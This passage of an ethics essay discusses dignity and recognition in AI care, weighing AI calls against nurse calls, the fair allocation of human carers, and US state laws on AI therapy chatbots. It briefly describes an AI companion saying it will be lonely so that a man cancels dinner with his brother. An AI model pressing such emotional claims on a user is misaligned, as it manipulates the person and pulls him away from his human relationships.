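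These are good reasons to involve older people in design and to keep paying carers, but weaker reasons to disregard what a particular person says she wants. Everybody's preferences adapt to some extent, and a woman who loves her allotment may have come to love it because she could never afford a large garden. Critics who dismiss every preference for a machine as adaptive also treat older people as though their opinions did not count.

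A care home could learn more about why residents prefer a robot by offering them more time with a human carer. Suppose 70 of its 100 residents choose a robot over a carer who has six minutes for them, but only 30 choose it over a carer who has twenty. Then 40 residents wanted to be less rushed, and it would be misleading to report that 70% prefer robots. The experiments in which people chose between human and AI empathy cannot show whether more time would change their choice, because they compared written replies and did not offer a carer with time to spare.

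The other 30 residents would still want the robot. Sparrow could say they are missing out on recognition, but he accepts that leading a life one has chosen is probably an important good. The home would need a strong reason to overrule them.

### Is it demeaning to treat a chatbot as a person?

Kreitmair and Sparrow are concerned with what people fail to receive from machines. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026), the philosophers van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen focus on how people treat machines, and argue that someone who treats a chatbot as a fellow moral agent violates her own self-respect.

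The argument starts from Darwall's view that respecting someone includes accepting their authority to make demands. This isn't humiliating between two people, because each accepts the other's authority. If only one did, it would be submission. A chatbot cannot accept anyone's authority, so a person who treats it as having authority over her lowers herself. On this view, people have a duty to themselves not to do that.

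Van der Rijt and colleagues illustrate this mainly with the legend that the Roman emperor Caligula tried to make his horse, Incitatus, a consul and to force the senators to heed its "advice". Being made to treat a horse as an equal would degrade the senators, although the horse cannot insult anybody. They think that thanking a toaster for fun is harmless, but that it would be different if someone insisted that you do it and sound as if you meant it. They compare this with the growing pressure to deal with chatbots, which now take considerable time and effort to avoid.

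They do not object to every use of a chatbot:

- **Finding information** is harmless if someone only asks for the weather in Oslo. Asking for a work schedule that doesn't "neglect" her family is more doubtful, because it requires a judgement about what neglect is.
- **Making a complaint** is worse. People who complain usually want someone to acknowledge sincerely that they were wronged, as well as a refund.
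- **Taking advice** from a chatbot is like asking a cash machine how to live.
- **Keeping a chatbot as a companion** is the most serious case, because friendship and love depend so heavily on each person recognising the other.

Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that many people with AI companions are probably playing make-believe, and that the companions may relieve loneliness. But they argue that someone who puts her interests above the demands of her dignity is a standard example of a person who lacks self-respect.

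The best reply is that people can talk to a chatbot as if it were a person without accepting that it has any authority. Van der Rijt and colleagues themselves say that respect involves an attitude, and that recognition has value only when it is genuine. If so, a woman who types "please" out of habit has not shown the chatbot respect, so she has not submitted to it either. The widow who says good night to her chatbot doesn't think it can demand anything of her, or that she owes it an apology if she closes the laptop halfway through its reply.

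They doubt that people can keep this distance, because companies design chatbots to seem human and even experienced users may sometimes forget that a chatbot is not a person. This is probably true of some people, but forgetting it for a moment is very different from believing that one must obey the chatbot.

One-sided respect between people is also a problem for the argument. When Brid, the care-home resident with no patience for visitors, shouted at a researcher to get out, the researcher left. Even if Brid's dementia had made her unable to respect anyone in return, the researcher would have been right to leave and would not have demeaned herself. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that Brid has moral standing and a chatbot does not. That is a good reply, but it means the mistake is deferring to something with no authority, whether or not it reciprocates, so people who don't defer to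 their chatbots aren't making it.

Some people do defer to AI companions. A man who cancels dinner with his brother because his companion says it will be lonely is treating a program as if it had a claim on his time. The self-respect argument seems right about him, even if he enjoys the evening. But that doesn't mean anyone may take the companion away. His brother has little more right to delete the app than the parents in Darwall's example had to insist on broccoli.

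The argument is also stronger where people have no choice. Caligula humiliates the senators by forcing the horse on them. A hospital would do something similar, though much milder, if it made frightened patients plead with a chatbot before letting them speak to a nurse.

### Compared with what?

According to Kreitmair, most patients who deal with chatbots do so because humans are unavailable or too expensive, not because they prefer chatbots. Her critics can object that a chatbot is better than a rushed conversation with a nurse, or no conversation at all. She replies that a staff shortage does not force health systems to provide inadequate care. There may be other solutions, perhaps some that use AI, but she does not try to work them out.

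This is a reasonable argument to make to a health minister, who has years to train nurses and raise their pay, but it doesn't help a ward manager who has one nurse and 40 patients to ring tonight. The manager may be right to use the machine even if the minister is wrong to rely on it permanently.

So whether an automated call is good enough depends partly on what the patient would get without it. The table shows how this applies to the woman with heart failure.

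| What she would get otherwise | What she gains from the AI call | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse who knows her and has time | A call whenever it suits her | Recognition, and someone who may notice what she leaves out |
| Three minutes with a nurse reading from a list | Time to ask questions | The chance that the nurse will stop and listen |
| A nurse who treats her as a nuisance | Advice without contempt | Someone who could apologise |
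| No call | Help with the mistimed tablet | Nothing |

The AI call lacks recognition in every row. That is a good reason to think the call is worse if she would otherwise speak to a nurse who knows her, but no reason to withhold it if nobody else would ring her. Kreitmair could still call such care inadequate, like the care on the earthquake ward with one nurse for sixty patients.

In a single conversation, misrecognition is usually worse than no recognition. A nurse who treats a patient as a nuisance shows her that another person thinks little of her. A machine that is not a subject has no opinion of her, so she has less reason to feel ashamed afterwards.

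Over a longer period, a lack of recognition may be worse than misrecognition. Prisons use solitary confinement as a punishment, although it spares prisoners the insults of other inmates. People can also correct misrecognition, as the couples living with long-term illness did by complaining to staff. In *Digital loneliness*, Jacobs (2024) argues that people can become lonely from a lack of recognition or from false recognition, in which others value them only as a means to an end. Jacobs suspects that AI companions make lonely people feel connected without including them in a community, so their loneliness continues in a digital form. The longer experiments on loneliness give this some support, but they lasted only weeks.

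The comparison also varies from patient to patient. Suppose a kind call from a nurse is worth 5 points of recognition, a hurried one 1 point and a contemptuous one −10, while a machine's call is worth 0. Staff are kind to one patient 70% of the time, hurried 20% of the time and contemptuous 10% of the time. They are kind to a homeless man only 20% of the time, and hurried and contemptuous 40% of the time each. The average values of a nurse's call are then:

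- For the first patient: (0.7 × 5) + (0.2 × 1) − (0.1 × 10) = 2.7
- For the homeless man: (0.2 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) − (0.4 × 10) = −2.6

The machine leaves the first patient worse off and the homeless man better off. The numbers are invented, but people whom staff often treat badly have more to gain from a machine, and some people interviewed about medical AI in the UK expected this.

### Who gets the human carers?

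A hospital could misuse this to justify sending nurses to its respectable patients and machines to its homeless ones, on the grounds that everyone was better off. Each homeless patient might have a better evening. But the hospital would be dealing with its staff's contempt by removing the patients they despise, like a school that moves a bullied child to another class and does nothing about the bullies. The people who run the hospital, rather than the machine, would be misrecognising these patients.

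The way an institution shares out human carers can therefore be insulting even if the machines work well. Suppose 1,000 patients go home from a hospital each month and its nurses have time to ring only 200, so 800 will get an automated call whatever the hospital does. If it gives the nurses to patients with the most expensive insurance, the others can reasonably conclude that the hospital values them less. If it gives them to patients who live alone, a man whose wife is at home may be disappointed to get the machine, but the hospital has not slighted him, because somebody else needs the nurse more.

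One test is whether the hospital could honestly explain its decision to the people who get the machine. Most people could accept being told that other patients have nobody to talk to, but not that they were chosen because they were unlikely to complain. Older people are at particular risk of being chosen for that reason. Officials who automated older people's care first because they expected the least resistance would be denying them what Sparrow calls respect, even if nobody involved felt any contempt.

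But care from a machine is not always the worse care, and many people in the UK interviews worried that some patients would miss out on medical AI. If automated calls caught far more cases of worsening heart failure than nurses did, a hospital that reserved the calls for its richest patients would insult everyone else. The insult comes from reserving what the hospital believes is better care for the people it considers more important, whether a machine or a person provides that care.

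### What laws on AI therapy protect

Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. As the chatbots become safer, the case for a ban will weaken if lawmakers' reason was safety, but not if it was that patients are owed recognition.

The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on AI therapy in August 2025. According to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, the head of the state's licensing department said that people deserved care from qualified professionals, not from programs that "generate responses that harm patients". The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is similarly to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems.

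The Act goes further than safety requires. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but may not let it conduct "therapeutic communication" with clients, which the Act defines to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. The ban would apply even to a perfectly safe chatbot, and nothing in the Act lets a client who prefers the machine waive it.

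The Act also exempts religious counselling and peer support, in which people who have lived with mental illness or addiction help others. Unlicensed people may therefore comfort others in ways that a therapist's chatbot may not. Illinois seems to be controlling who may offer treatment rather than protecting recognition, since the Act also exempts self-help materials, which cannot recognise anyone. Licensing laws likewise stop gifted amateurs from practising as therapists, however much clients like their work. The Act makes therapists fully responsible for the AI they use, which is closer to Wagner's concern with answerability than to Kreitmair's concern with recognition.

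Reasons of dignity are easier to find in the campaign for a similar California bill, SB 903. A statement from Senator Padilla's office called the bill a safeguard for "dignity, privacy, and quality of care". In another statement from the office, the head of an association of therapists said that clients trust "the human on the other side of that conversation" and warned that AI can miss emotional cues and make psychotic episodes worse. The legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), cites reliance on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight and cases that ended tragically.

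The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, partly because professionals would have had to approve the results of routine screening. On the same day, he vetoed a bill to protect clinicians who override an AI system's advice. He signed another that stops AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians.

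Laws on AI companions are mainly about safety and honesty too. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that they focus on requiring providers to tell users they are dealing with AI, protect children, respond to crises and avoid false claims about professional licences. California has since added independent child safety audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Rules like these do not stop an adult who knows her companion is a machine from preferring it to people.

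A ban on AI therapy also does not provide anyone with a therapist, so legislators who believe that patients are owed human care would have to pay for it as well. Suppose a depressed woman faces a six-month wait for treatment, and a chatbot would help her as much as Therabot helped people in its trial. If her state bans it, she may get no care, or turn to a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed for therapy.
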